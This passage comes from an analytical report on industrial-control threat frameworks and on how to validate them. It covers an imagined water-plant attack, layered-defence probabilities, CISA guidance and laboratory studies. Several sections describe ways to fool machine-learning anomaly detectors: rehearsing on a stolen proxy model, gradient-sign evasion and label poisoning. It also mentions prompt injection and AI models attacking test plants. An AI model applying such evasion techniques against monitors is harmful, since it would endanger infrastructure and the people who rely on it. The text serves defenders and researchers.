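They regarded a fuller table as a more resilient defence, because an attacker who changes one part of an attack may still run into a defence against another part. Their case study from March 2009 supports this. On 3 March, Lockheed Martin's security team caught an email to five employees with a malicious document attached. A similar email came the next day. A third, on 23 March, had a new sender, a new subject and an exploit for a flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. Microsoft did not issue a patch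 until 12 May, so for seven weeks the defenders could not use patching, the table's "deny" entry for exploitation. They blocked the email anyway, because the attacker had reused a network address from the second attempt and the backdoor from both earlier attempts.

This is good evidence that defences at other stages can make up for a missing patch. But it comes from one campaign, described by the people who stopped it, and the attacker made their work easier by reusing parts.

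### A water plant with a misled detector

Most of the entries in the courses-of-action table are ways to look for malicious files, code or network traffic. An attacker targeting an AI model may need only false data, so ATLAS is the natural place to look for defences. MITRE ATLAS (2026) numbers its mitigations up to 36 and links them to the techniques they are meant to counter, with a short reason for each link. For example, "Predictive AI Model Hardening" means designing and training a model to withstand deceptive inputs. ATLAS links it to eight techniques and sub-techniques. The reason given for one of these links, that hardened models are harder to evade, adds little to the definition of hardening.

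*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) describes how an attacker could damage an industrial plant, either by commanding the machinery directly or by falsifying sensor readings so that the controller or the operators do the damage themselves. It also warns that attackers could craft data to hide an attack from a detector based on machine learning. This was a forecast based on research and earlier attacks, and Cary and Cebul knew of no past attack that needed AI to explain it.

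In an imaginary plant, a pump fills a storage tank, and a controller stops the pump when a sensor shows that the tank is full. A database called a data historian keeps past readings. An anomaly detector, trained on those records, compares the level with the flow and the state of the pump, and raises an alarm if they are inconsistent. The attacker already has a foothold in the control network and wants the tank to overflow. Falsely reporting a low level would keep the pump running, but the detector might raise an alarm because water is going in and the reported level isn't rising as it should. The false readings therefore have to keep the pump running without setting off the alarm.

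| Step | Technique | Defence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy past readings and details of the detector | AI Artifact Collection (ATLAS) | Restrict access to the historian and the model | A stolen engineer's account has legitimate access |
| Build a substitute detector and rehearse on it | Create Proxy AI Model; Verify Attack (ATLAS) | Publish little about the model; limit what its outputs reveal | The rehearsal takes place on the attacker's computers |
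| Prepare readings that look normal | Craft Adversarial Data (ATLAS) | Harden the model | The attacker may find false data unlike the examples used in training |
| Send the false readings | Spoof Reporting Message (ATT&CK for ICS) | Authenticate sensor messages; add a different kind of sensor | A sensor that someone has tampered with sends authentic but false messages |
| Get past the detector | Evade AI Model (ATLAS) | Use several different models; check inputs before the model sees them | Models trained on the same records may share a blind spot |
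| Overfill the tank | Manipulation of Control (ATT&CK for ICS) | A float switch that cuts the pump's power without using the network | The float can stick, and it protects only against overfilling |

The rehearsal is the hardest step to defend against, because nobody at the plant can see it. ATLAS recommends limiting how often someone can query a model, but notes that this may not help against an attack on an offline copy. Defenders therefore have the best chance of disrupting the rehearsal one step earlier, when the attacker copies the data. Cary and Cebul's first recommendation is to protect the historian for the same reason. This kind of preparation has been slow, taking as much as seven months in one past operation, which gives defenders a fair chance to find the attackers.

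Some of the ATLAS mitigations need translating for a water plant. The one on combining sensors lists cameras, radar, lidar and microphones, and covers other sensors with a general phrase. A utility would more likely use a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank, which measures water depth in another way. The gauge should also have its own route to the operators, because an attacker who takes over a controller shared by both sensors can falsify both readings.

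The table includes the float switch because it doesn't use the model, the sensor readings or the network, so it works even if every defence above it has failed. Cary and Cebul noted that mechanical devices disconnected from the control network, such as a pressure release valve, can limit the damage and can't be reached by a cyberattack. A safety system on the network is less dependable. Intruders targeted one at a Saudi plant in 2017, and the plant avoided physical damage because a mistake in their malware made the system shut everything down.

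An attacker could also cause so many false alarms that the operators stop paying attention. ATLAS has a technique for this, and one of the mitigations linked to it is to limit the number and rate of queries. That is sensible for a public service but not for a plant detector, which has to read every measurement. A utility that copied the link from the catalogue into its own mapping would be listing a defence it could not use.

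ATLAS grades the evidence for each technique, and every technique in the table has one of the top two grades, "demonstrated" or "realized". Real attackers have used the "realized" techniques, but possibly against a very different target, such as the tax authority's facial recognition system. The grade for evasion does not show that anyone has fooled a detector at a working water plant, although researchers have measured such attacks on test beds.

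### What one broken link is worth

Hutchins and colleagues argued that an attacker must complete every stage, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". They concluded that persistent attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders. The argument holds for a defence that always works, at a stage the attacker can't avoid, but real defences stop only some attempts. The calculations below show how much this matters, using figures invented for illustration.

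Suppose a plant has seven defences, one for each stage, and each stops 30% of the attempts that reach it. If the defences are independent, the share of attempts that gets past all of them is

0.7<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.08, or about 8%.

This is a strong argument for having several layers. Each of these defences stops only 30% of attempts, but seven together stop 92%, as many as one excellent defence would. This claim is weaker than "just one mitigation", and it depends on two assumptions.

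One is that the attacker has to face all seven defences. Intruders like those at Aliquippa can skip much of the chain. If the attacker avoids three stages, only four defences remain:

0.7<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.24, or about 24%.

The other assumption is independence. Suppose all seven defences rely on one monitoring feed, which is down 20% of the time. When it is down, nothing stops the attacker. When it is up, the defences work as before:

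0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.27, or about 27%.

Adding more defences to the same feed would barely help. Even a hundred of them would let through at least 20% of attempts, because none of them works during an outage. Adding one defence that is no better than the others but doesn't use the feed would cut the share of attempts that get through from 27% to 19%. The argument for the float switch is the same.

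Defences can also fail together without sharing any equipment, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose that each defence stops 50% of attempts by novices but only 10% of those by experts, and that the two groups make equal numbers of attempts. The average is still 30%, but about 24% of all attempts succeed, three times as many as in the simple calculation, and nearly all the successful ones come from experts. An attacker who has got past four defences is probably skilled, so the fifth is less likely to work than its average suggests.

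Engineers in other fields have long worried that layers of defence can look ample on paper but fail together in a single event. Ee and colleagues quote the American nuclear regulator's definition of defence in depth, which calls for "multiple independent and redundant layers". They also describe a 1961 accident over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in which a B-52 bomber broke up in the air and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs, which had four safety mechanisms, began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, so only the fourth, a single switch, prevented the explosion.

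Repeated attempts can help either side. If each attempt has an 8% chance and nothing changes in between, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. But defenders may learn from the failures, as Lockheed Martin's did in 2009, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed. Hutchins and colleagues' claim that attackers have no inherent advantage holds if defenders add countermeasures faster than attackers adapt. That was easier when attackers wrote emails by hand. AI models that switch methods when they meet an obstacle, as they did in Booz Allen's tests, leave defenders less time to learn between attempts.

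### Official guidance on AI in operational technology

The main official advice on this subject is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, notified the sector a day later in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025). The guidance is for utilities that add AI to their own control systems, so it applies to the water plant's detector more than to an intruder who uses AI as a tool.

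The agencies recommend that security teams who use ATT&CK to map attackers' behaviour also use ATLAS. Their guidance is about industrial equipment, but this passage surprisingly names ATT&CK's catalogue for business networks, not the one for control systems. A plant that followed it exactly would have techniques for attacking the detector, but would need another source for the effects on the pump.

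Several of the other recommendations correspond to rows of the water-plant table:

- **Data:** protect network diagrams, safety information and process measurements. Gathering operational data in one place for an AI system creates a risk of its own, because an attacker could use it to plan a more precise attack.
- **Connections:** send data out of the control network to the AI system, and avoid giving that system a permanent way in.
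- **Checking the model:** train staff to confirm its outputs by other means, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. At the imaginary plant, someone could walk over and look at the tank.
- **Fallback:** set safe operating limits, decide in advance when to return to control without AI, and plan how to bypass the AI system during an incident.
- **Human control:** limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. Large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

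The fallback advice is probably the most valuable, because it allows for the model sometimes being wrong and doesn't require anyone to know why. In the water-plant attack, however, if the trigger for switching to manual control is an odd result from the detector, a successful evasion never sets it off. The trigger has to come from something the attacker hasn't falsified.

CISA and its partners also ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. This comparison deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a detector makes one check a minute and raises a false alarm in one check in a thousand. It would raise more than 500 false alarms a year. If the plant suffers one attack in ten years, operators would see over 5,000 false alarms for each real one, and could understandably start ignoring the detector.

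The agencies' own example shows how easily a measurable target can be left out. A fictional company wants AI to predict when a generator will fail, with business targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The agencies set no figure for false alarms, requiring only that the alarms be rare and come with enough context for operators to act on them.

All the advice is voluntary. The agencies explain the reason for most of it but do not estimate how much any measure would reduce the risk, so a utility that could afford only two measures would have to choose them on other grounds. The agencies acknowledge some limits, including that current international standards for AI are mostly about office systems and that it is still unclear whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use.

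### Named, installed and shown to work

An entry in a defence mapping may mean only that someone has named a defence, not that the plant has installed it or that it would work. For example, the water-plant table names a float switch. That defence is installed if the plant's tank has a float switch connected to its pump. To show that it works, someone has to lift the float and see the pump stop, and repeat the test periodically because floats stick.

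A defence that exists only in the table stops no attempts. If three of the seven defences exist only there, 24% of attempts get through, the same as if the attacker had skipped three stages.

It is hard to show that a hardened detector works, even though installing one is easy. Testing it on the false readings used in its training proves very little, because a real attacker would look for others. For a related defence, which cleans up suspicious inputs before the model sees them, ATLAS likewise recommends testing against an attacker who knows about the cleaning and adapts to it.

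Security teams often show their defences on a heatmap, an ATT&CK table in which they colour the techniques they believe they can detect. A coloured square doesn't show whether the detection runs on every machine or on one, or how easily an attacker could avoid it. An entry in *Blog Posts* by CTID, a research centre at MITRE, describes a way to measure how widely a team has deployed a detection and how good it is.

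ATLAS has a similar gap. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that lets users sort attack techniques by the strength of the evidence for them, but mitigations such as model hardening are not graded this way. Readers can therefore find out whether an attack has worked in practice, but not whether the suggested defence has ever stopped one.

In July 2026, MITRE ATLAS added a mitigation that could help close this gap. Under it, organisations should regularly attack their own AI systems, with permission and with success criteria agreed in advance, and test again after fixing what they find. They should also measure the effect on the model separately from the effect on the whole system. For the water plant, the first measure could be how often the detector misses false readings, and the second whether the tank overflows. These results could differ completely, because even if the detector misses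 every false reading, which is a serious failure, the town will still have water if the float switch stops the pump each time.

MITRE's research centre has begun writing playbooks for staging attacks on AI systems, according to Cunningham and Dotter. The first scenarios involve prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, so a utility that wants to test an anomaly detector will probably have to write its own playbook.

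## What a scenario that fits a framework shows

Kaloudi and Li found a place in their framework for every step of the smart-grid attack they had written. A framework can "work" in several senses, and a result like this from one written scenario supports some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What one written scenario can do |
|---|---|---|
| The categories can describe an attack | One attack, told in full | Establish the claim |
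| The categories cover most attacks | A fair sample of attacks | Refute "all", but not establish "most" |
| The framework reveals something a simpler one misses | The same attack analysed with both | Establish it for that attack, if the author makes the comparison |
| Other people can apply the categories consistently | Several people sorting the same steps separately | Supply the steps to sort |
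| The defences work | Tests on real or simulated equipment | Name the defences to test |
| The attack is likely | Past attacks, or an estimate for each condition | List the conditions |

Of the things on this list, a scenario that fits a framework shows only that the framework can describe one attack. That shows very little, because a framework whose only category was "attacker actions" could describe it too.

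A scenario that does not fit the framework would be more informative than one that does, because a single attack outside the framework would refute a claim that it covers all attacks. Readers rarely see such a scenario, probably because an author who finds one can revise the scenario or the framework before publishing.

### From "it fits" to "it is valid"

Authors seldom spell out how a fitting scenario is supposed to validate a framework. The argument seems to need four premises:

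1. Every step of the scenario has a place in the framework.
2. The scenario resembles the attacks the framework is meant for.
3. A poor framework would probably not have fitted the scenario.
4. A framework that fits such attacks does the job its authors designed it for.

If all four are true, the fit is decent evidence that the framework is valid.

All the steps in a scenario usually fit the framework, but broad categories, such as the kill chain's last stage, make this easy. The author also decides what counts as a step, and the scenario can't test whether the framework covers steps it leaves out, such as the first break-in in the smart-grid scenario.

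It is harder to show that an imagined scenario resembles real attacks, because there may be studies supporting each step but none supporting the full sequence.

The premise that a poor framework would have failed is the weakest, because the same people usually write both the framework and the scenario. They know the categories when they invent the attack, so they are likely to think of steps that fit. The framework and scenario may also share sources. Kaloudi and Li reused four of the framework's studies in the scenario, which makes a good fit easier to achieve.

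The last premise depends on what the framework is for. *Design Science in IS Research* (Hevner et al., 2004) holds that the basic questions about any new artefact are what utility it provides and what demonstrates that utility. A threat framework for defenders should presumably help them defend better, and an attack can fit all seven stages perfectly without leading to better defences.

Using a worked scenario to illustrate a framework is not circular if the author calls it an illustration, as Kaloudi and Li did. The scenario shows readers what the categories mean, and it may expose confusion that the author missed when thinking in the abstract. Every framework needs something like this before anyone can test it.

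Design science, the branch of information-systems research that builds and assesses useful artefacts, also accepts illustration as a form of evaluation. Hevner et al. sort evaluation methods into observational, analytical, experimental, testing and descriptive groups. They put scenarios in the descriptive group, which they would reserve for especially innovative artefacts that may be infeasible to evaluate any other way. Kaloudi and Li could fairly have claimed this exception in 2020, when they knew of no AI-based attack on a power grid to study. The exception is harder to claim in late 2026, now that the Monterrey intrusion is on record and AI models are attacking test plants in laboratories.

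Researchers in this tradition also distinguish demonstrating an artefact, which means using it on at least one instance of the problem, from evaluating it, which means comparing the results with objectives set earlier. A scenario that fits the framework is a demonstration, and it becomes an evaluation only if the author has stated an objective that the framework could fail to meet.

*An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch et al., 2022) reviewed 164 articles on taxonomies, or classification schemes, in information systems and found that only 56 evaluated the taxonomy. The most common method was an illustrative scenario with real-world objects, at 58%, compared with 9% for expert interviews. An author who works through a scenario therefore does more than most, though the scenarios counted in the review used real objects rather than invented ones.

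### Criteria for a good taxonomy

Authors can also assess a framework without any attack, by checking how well they have constructed it. A popular set of criteria comes from Nickerson and two colleagues, who proposed them in 2013 as conditions for deciding when a taxonomy is finished. Eight are objective, for example that no category repeats another and that every category has at least one member. The other five are matters of judgement:

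- **Concise:** few enough categories for a person to keep in mind.
- **Robust:** enough categories to tell the objects apart.
- **Comprehensive:** a place for every known object in the field.
- **Extendible:** room for new categories when new kinds of object appear.
- **Explanatory:** categories that help people understand the objects, beyond merely describing them.

Conciseness and robustness conflict, so an author has to strike a balance between them.

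Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, applied all thirteen conditions to a new taxonomy of attackers. The taxonomy is mainly for developers of open-weight models, which can't be recalled once they are released for anyone to download, so the developer has to decide before release which attackers to worry about. It rates an attacker on technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five each, which allows 12,500 profiles.

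By Zhang's own assessment, the taxonomy meets every condition. Some of these judgments are easy to check, such as the claim that six attributes is a manageable number. Others would be more convincing from someone else. For example, one condition requires the author to have examined all the objects or a representative sample, which here would mean a sample of attackers. Zhang answers that the attributes came from a full review of the literature on threats, but reading what experts consider important is different from trying to classify a few dozen known groups.

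Another condition is that tiers must not overlap. Zhang considers it met, but a gang of four could fit two of the organisation tiers. A "siloed" actor is one person or a cluster of two to four, and a "group" is roughly four to twelve people under informal leadership. Leadership is supposed to determine which tier applies, but outsiders often don't know whether a gang has a leader. Two analysts could easily put the same gang in different tiers, and an author checking the tiers alone would probably not notice the overlap.

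These criteria can catch a badly built taxonomy, but a taxonomy that meets them may still not be useful in practice. Nickerson and colleagues recognised this and, as Kundisch et al. point out, could offer only one sufficient condition, that "a taxonomy is useful if others use it". The kill chain and ATT&CK are widely used and so meet this condition, but a new framework cannot because it has no users yet. People may also use a framework as much from habit as for its merits.

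### How far a fit should change a reader's mind

Bayes' theorem makes it possible to put a number on the circularity problem. A reader starts with some odds that the framework is good. After learning that a scenario fits, the reader should multiply those odds by the evidence ratio:

evidence ratio = P(fit | good framework) / P(fit | poor framework)

A ratio of 1 means that the fit is worthless as evidence. All the figures below are invented for illustration.

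Suppose a good framework can describe 90% of the attacks it is meant for and a poor one only 40%. Someone who has never seen the framework picks one of those attacks at random, and it fits. That result is 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 times as likely if the framework is good as if it is poor. A reader who was 50% confident that the framework is good should now be about 69% confident, which is a worthwhile gain from one scenario.

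If the framework's author chooses the attack, a good framework is certain to fit it. A poor one will fit with a probability of perhaps 0.95, because it can describe 40% of attacks, which gives the author many to choose from. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, so a fit should raise the reader's confidence that the framework is good from 50% to 51%.

A figure of 0.95 may seem unfair to authors, but it doesn't require any dishonesty. Imagine an author with a poor framework who sketches six attacks at random and writes up one that fits. The chance that at least one of the six fits is

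1 − 0.6<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.95.

Discarding a few unpromising drafts, which most writers do without a second thought, is enough to reduce the ratio from 2.25 to 1.05.

More scenarios of the same kind don't help much. It would take sixteen author-chosen scenarios to provide as much evidence as one independent scenario. Even sixteen is an underestimate, because the scenarios aren't separate evidence when they all come from the same person with the same blind spots.

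The reader also learns more from the independent scenario if it doesn't fit. A good framework fails to fit 10% of attacks and a poor one 60%, so a misfit is one sixth as likely with a good framework as with a poor one, and the reader's confidence that the framework is good should fall from 50% to about 14%. An author who wants to learn whether a framework is good should therefore want scenarios that might not fit it.

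### AegisShield and the share of threats that can be mapped

Grofsky (2025) used thousands of AI-generated threats instead of a single scenario. Grofsky built AegisShield, a tool for organisations without security specialists, which uses generative AI to list threats from a description of a system. It follows STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme that divides threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The tool writes three threats for each category, or 18 per run. Grofsky ran it 30 times on each of 15 systems described in published case studies, producing 8,100 threats.

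The tool then tried to match each threat to a technique in ATT&CK. The AI model generated keywords, a search of ATT&CK's names and descriptions returned up to 25 candidates, and the model picked one. The tool found a match for 6,921 threats, or 85.4%. Grofsky had set a threshold of 80% and counted this as a success.

The figure measures how often the search found a technique that the model then chose. This matters to someone building such a tool, since the catalogue adds nothing to a threat with no match. The figure does not measure how often the choice was right. Grofsky found 93 threats for which the model had generated an identifier that does not exist, and counted them as unmapped. But a real identifier attached to the wrong threat would count as a success.

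It also doesn't measure what share of real-world attacks ATT&CK covers. The threats came from a language model rather than from real incidents, and some of the failures had little to do with gaps in the catalogue. For example, Grofsky notes elsewhere that ATT&CK has techniques for tampering with firmware, yet a threat involving malicious firmware updates for drones went unmapped, apparently because of the keywords.

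In other cases, the tool was right to leave a threat unmapped, and forcing a match would have raised its mapping rate but made it less useful. Repudiation threats had the lowest rate, 73.5%, compared with 94.0% for spoofing. One of the unmapped repudiation threats was a user who denies having looked at sensitive data. Grofsky observes that this is often a legal matter and not an attacker's technique, so there is no reason for ATT&CK to include it.

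The sample is also smaller than it looks. Grofsky reports that the result is significantly above 80%, with a lower confidence bound of 84.8%, but that calculation assumes the 8,100 threats are independent. They come from 15 system descriptions, each run 30 times through the same tool, so the result for another system could be quite different.

A second measure in the same study is closer to an independent test, because it compared AegisShield's output with threats identified by experts who had never seen the tool. The 15 case studies contained 243 of these expert threats. Grofsky used a language model to score how similar in meaning each generated threat was to the expert threats in the same STRIDE category, where a score of 1 meant identical. The average score was about 0.51. A run succeeded if at least one of its threats scored 0.7 or more against an expert threat, and a system passed if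 significantly more than half of its runs succeeded.

Fourteen of the 15 systems passed. This is encouraging, but the test was lenient, since a run could miss nearly everything the experts had found and still succeed with one match. The exception, which matters for anyone interested in infrastructure, was a system of connected devices in the energy sector, where 19 of the 30 runs succeeded. Grofsky suggests that the experts in that case had used more rigid classification schemes than STRIDE.

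### Why detail persuades

A scenario can also affect how likely a reader thinks an attack is. A bare statement that hackers might black out half a country is easy to dismiss. It becomes more believable when the author explains who the hackers are, how they get in and why the engineers can't stop them, because each detail supplies a reason for the next. But each added detail is another thing that has to happen, so it can only lower the probability of the whole story or leave it unchanged. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the fuller story more probable the conjunction fallacy.

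A 2024 threat model of the American electric grid is a useful example because its author tried to be careful. The model was meant to determine whether a cyberattack could cause more than $100 billion in damage, ten times the estimated cost of NotPetya, the most expensive attack so far. It builds on *Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge. In that report's scenario, malware damages 50 generators on the network that serves the eastern two-thirds of the United States. Losing a tenth of its generating capacity causes the whole network to fail, and full recovery takes weeks.

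According to the threat model, the middle of this story is implausible. Grids keep reserves, and most undamaged American plants can restart quickly. Losing a tenth of capacity might cause a total blackout, but around 90% of service should return within a day. To keep half the power off for longer, the attackers would have to damage about 400 generators, not 50.

The threat model therefore describes a different route that needs fewer compromised machines. Attackers use the generators they control to set off a disturbance that spreads across the network and causes a blackout. They wait about a day, until the power is nearly back, and do it again. The authorities, now afraid of permanent damage, keep much of the grid off while investigators check it plant by plant.

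As a story, this is a clear improvement. It explains why the outage lasts, which the Lloyd's version did not do convincingly. But for the damage to reach $100 billion, all of these things have to happen:

- The attackers get into enough plants.
- Nobody notices during months of preparation.
- The disturbance spreads across the network.
- Safety equipment at key sites fails to prevent damage.
- Some of the attackers' access survives the first response.
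- The second strike also works.
- The authorities keep the power off for more than three days.

If each of the seven had an 80% chance once the ones before it had happened, the whole sequence would have a 21% chance. At 50% each, that chance would be below 1%. These figures are illustrative and assume that somebody attempts the attack. The author called the scenario highly speculative and put the chance of a successful attack on this scale at perhaps 0.1–1% a year, describing this as an informed guess.

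Since then, AI models have reached every goal that Booz Allen set them on a test plant. That should raise the estimate for some of the conditions, particularly getting in, but it has almost no bearing on whether frightened officials would keep the power off.

Each condition added to a scenario lowers its probability, but the risk of a blackout may still be more than negligible. There may be many other ways to cause one, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is higher than the chance of any single scenario. A utility should mostly care about whether a blackout happens, and a scenario with one named attacker and one exact sequence can distract from that, especially if the utility then prepares for that sequence alone.

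Detail is still useful because it gives critics something to check. The threat model's author could challenge *Business Blackout* because Lloyd's had stated the number of generators and the recovery times. Outsiders can do much less to check how the malware worked, because Lloyd's published only superficial details of it for security reasons.

### A stronger test

Most of these problems have practical remedies. One is to have someone other than the framework's author choose the scenarios. A person who has not seen the categories could write the attacks or draw them at random from published incident reports, including the dull ones. Ten attacks would be enough to learn a good deal. The framework could pass if at least seven of them fit. With the same invented figures as before, a good framework would pass about 99% of the time and a poor one about 5%. The evidence ratio for a pass is 18, which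 would raise an undecided reader's confidence that the framework is good from 50% to about 95%.

Another remedy is to try rival frameworks on the same case. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* with three methods for finding threats to systems that use generative AI. A small company supplied the case, a system that reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports for them. The researchers compared the results with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, an outside list by security practitioners of the main risks of software built on language models.

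One of the ten risks did not apply to the system. Of the other nine, two of the methods found four each and the remaining method found three, having missed prompt injection, which is first on the list. All three methods missed the same five:

- weaknesses in third-party components
- unsafe handling of the model's output
- giving the model too much freedom to act
- leaks of its hidden instructions
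- misinformation

Each method had produced a respectable set of threats for a real system, and its designers could have presented the case as a successful illustration. Comparing the methods with one another would have shown that at least one had missed prompt injection, but finding the five gaps they all shared required the outside list.

The outside list is only one view of which threats matter, and it may favor some methods over others. ThreatFinderAI, which did best overall, draws on another collection of AI threats from the same foundation. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also acknowledge that they had to decide which OWASP category each threat belonged to, and that a single case cannot support general conclusions.

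Seven of the company's developers also gave their opinions. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one of the three methods with supporting software, and one developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". They wanted templates, short training sessions and a link to their task-tracking system. This is useful evidence about what might persuade a small company to adopt a method. But the developers had read a report on the results and had not applied the methods themselves, so their answers don't show whether they would have found the same threats.

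To find that out, several people have to apply the framework to the same attack without consulting one another. Simple percentages of agreement are misleading here, because people who favour the same few categories will often agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two people agree on 70% of steps and would have agreed on 30% by chance, kappa is 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. Some of the people should come from the utilities the framework is meant for. Kaloudi and Li's framework might do poorly on this test, since they themselves placed four of their eleven studies under two stages.

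The last remedy, which takes almost no effort, is for the author to write down what would count as a failure before anyone sees the scenarios. Similarly, Zhang recommends that developers specify the attacker they have in mind before they test for dangerous AI capabilities. The remedy is modeled on the pre-analysis plan, which researchers in medicine and economics use to commit themselves to a method before they see results that might tempt them to change it.

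For a threat framework, the list of failures might include a step that no category describes, a step that fits two categories equally well, and a recommended defence that the plant could not use. It might also include an attacker achieving the objective before the final stage, because the order of the stages would then mislead a defender about how much time was left. Kaloudi and Li's own scenario would count as a failure by that rule, since the attacker can switch off the meters at stage four of seven.

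## Laboratory and simulation tests of single attack steps

A worked scenario may include a one-line step in which the attacker gets past the anomaly detector. To test that step, a researcher has to choose a detector, decide what the attacker knows, change some data and count the detector's mistakes. This produces a measurement that other people can repeat. How well it applies to a working plant depends mostly on what advantages the researcher assumed the attacker already had and what the test bed left out.

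### Two attack stages out of seven

In *(Gen)AI Versus (Gen)AI in Industrial Control Cybersecurity* (2024), Zhang, Pal and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied the kill chain to attacks that use generative AI against industrial control systems. They described how AI could help an attacker at each of the seven stages and how it could help a defender.

Most of the argument rests on past incidents. For example, ransomware in 2020 targeted 64 industrial processes, and the MIT team expected AI-assisted successors to target more. On the defensive side, they thought that an AI firewall made for industrial networks would probably have stopped a 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid. These are reasonable guesses, but nobody tested them. The experiments consist of three simulations:

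- **Writing attack code (weaponization):** GPT-4, then a leading language model, edited the software of a motor drive to remove its protection against excess voltage. It also wrote a program to flood a controller with false values.
- **Finding out about a target (reconnaissance):** Perplexity, an AI search engine, looked for public information about an American utility. It found a document listing the communication protocols of the utility's controllers, and inferred from another that the utility probably used Microsoft software.
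- **Reading logs (defence):** GPT-4 explained a record of failed logins to a database. It pointed out that some were attempts on powerful accounts and recommended checking where they came from.

Zhang and colleagues judged the attack code by how closely it resembled existing code. Earlier researchers had shown on real hardware that removing a drive's voltage protection can make its capacitors explode, and GPT-4's code looked much like theirs. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI could produce the same result, but they did not run the code on a drive and said they could not guarantee that it was correct. They also gave GPT-4 a lot of help, providing the code to edit in one case and the original author's description of the attack in the other. The published versions may also have been in its training data.

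They also said that AI greatly reduces the time these tasks take, but they did not time a person doing the same work. A patient person with an ordinary search engine might also have found the protocol document.

No attack experiment supports the other five stages. For command and control, for instance, the MIT team argued that AI could easily disguise an attacker's messages as normal traffic in Modbus, a common industrial protocol, but did not test this. Better evidence for the code-writing stage has since come from outside the laboratory, in the August 2026 warning about AI-generated scripts.

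### Fooling a water plant's detector

In *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) tried to get false data past a detector, a step that also appears in the earlier water-plant mapping. They used a simulation of water chlorination that the group at Edinburgh Napier University built when a pandemic lockdown kept them away from their physical equipment. Cold water stands for untreated water and hot water for chlorine. A simulated controller runs the pumps to meet a week of demand from a small city.

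The researchers recorded about three million events and used 120,000 of them, half from normal operation and half from attacks on the plant's sensors or target settings. They trained three kinds of detector on these events: logistic regression (a simple linear model), a support vector machine (which can draw a more complicated boundary between normal and abnormal) and a small neural network. The detectors used temperature, tank level, cold-water flow and the voltage of one pump to distinguish attacks from normal operation.

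One measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack record a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

They then attacked the detectors in two ways. In the poisoning attacks, the attacker relabels attacks in the training data as normal and normal records as attacks, either at random or by picking the records that will do the most damage. In the evasion attacks, the attacker leaves the training alone and alters the readings that the finished detector checks. One evasion method, the fast gradient sign method, changes every reading *x* according to

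*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub>*L*)

where *L* is the detector's error and ε is the size of the change. In words, each reading moves up or down by the same amount, in whichever direction makes the detector more wrong. The other method, which uses a saliency map, changes only the readings that most affect the detector's answer.

| Detector | No attack | Random relabelling | Targeted relabelling | Gradient sign | Saliency map |
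|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.49 | 0.655 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Support vector machine | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Neural network | 0.99 | – | – | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Under attack, the neural network's performance fell from nearly perfect to mediocre, but this was almost as good as logistic regression's performance without an attack. A utility choosing between the two would still do better with the neural network.

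The figures for random relabelling probably matter least, although they look the most alarming. The researchers relabelled up to 70% of the records, and a detector trained on data with more than half the labels wrong learns the opposite of the truth. Random relabelling had little effect below that point. Targeted relabelling did damage at a lower share of records, which makes it the more realistic threat, but an attacker would still have to rewrite a large part of a utility's records without anyone noticing.

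The evasion attacks need less tampering but more knowledge. The attacker needs the detector itself or a close copy to work out which direction to shift the measurements to increase its error. Some of the changes were also large. The researchers scaled the measurements to a range of 0 to 1 and tried values of ε from 0.05 to 0.3. If the recorded tank level varied by two metres, the largest change would be 60 centimetres, which a second gauge would easily reveal.

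The gradient sign method also treats the four readings as unrelated numbers. In a real tank, flow and level depend on each other, so some combinations of false readings are physically impossible. The Napier team altered stored records after the simulated plant finished running, so they did not find out whether the false readings could occur together or how they would have affected the chlorine.

Moradpoor and colleagues describe two earlier studies that used SWaT, a water-purification test bed with real pumps and tanks. In one, the attackers raised the system's false alarms by up to 80%, and in the other they poisoned neural-network detectors.

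### Copying a model from its answers

An attacker who cannot get hold of a detector may be able to train a copy of it. This is one of six attacks on machine learning for nuclear reactors in *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022), which describes a project led by Idaho National Laboratory. The project is particularly useful here because it started from written scenarios. The laboratory had imagined the six attacks a year earlier, and it then gave them to research teams of mostly undergraduates at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University to turn into working prototypes. Both teams subverted a model, for example by making it misclassify a disturbance in the reactor.

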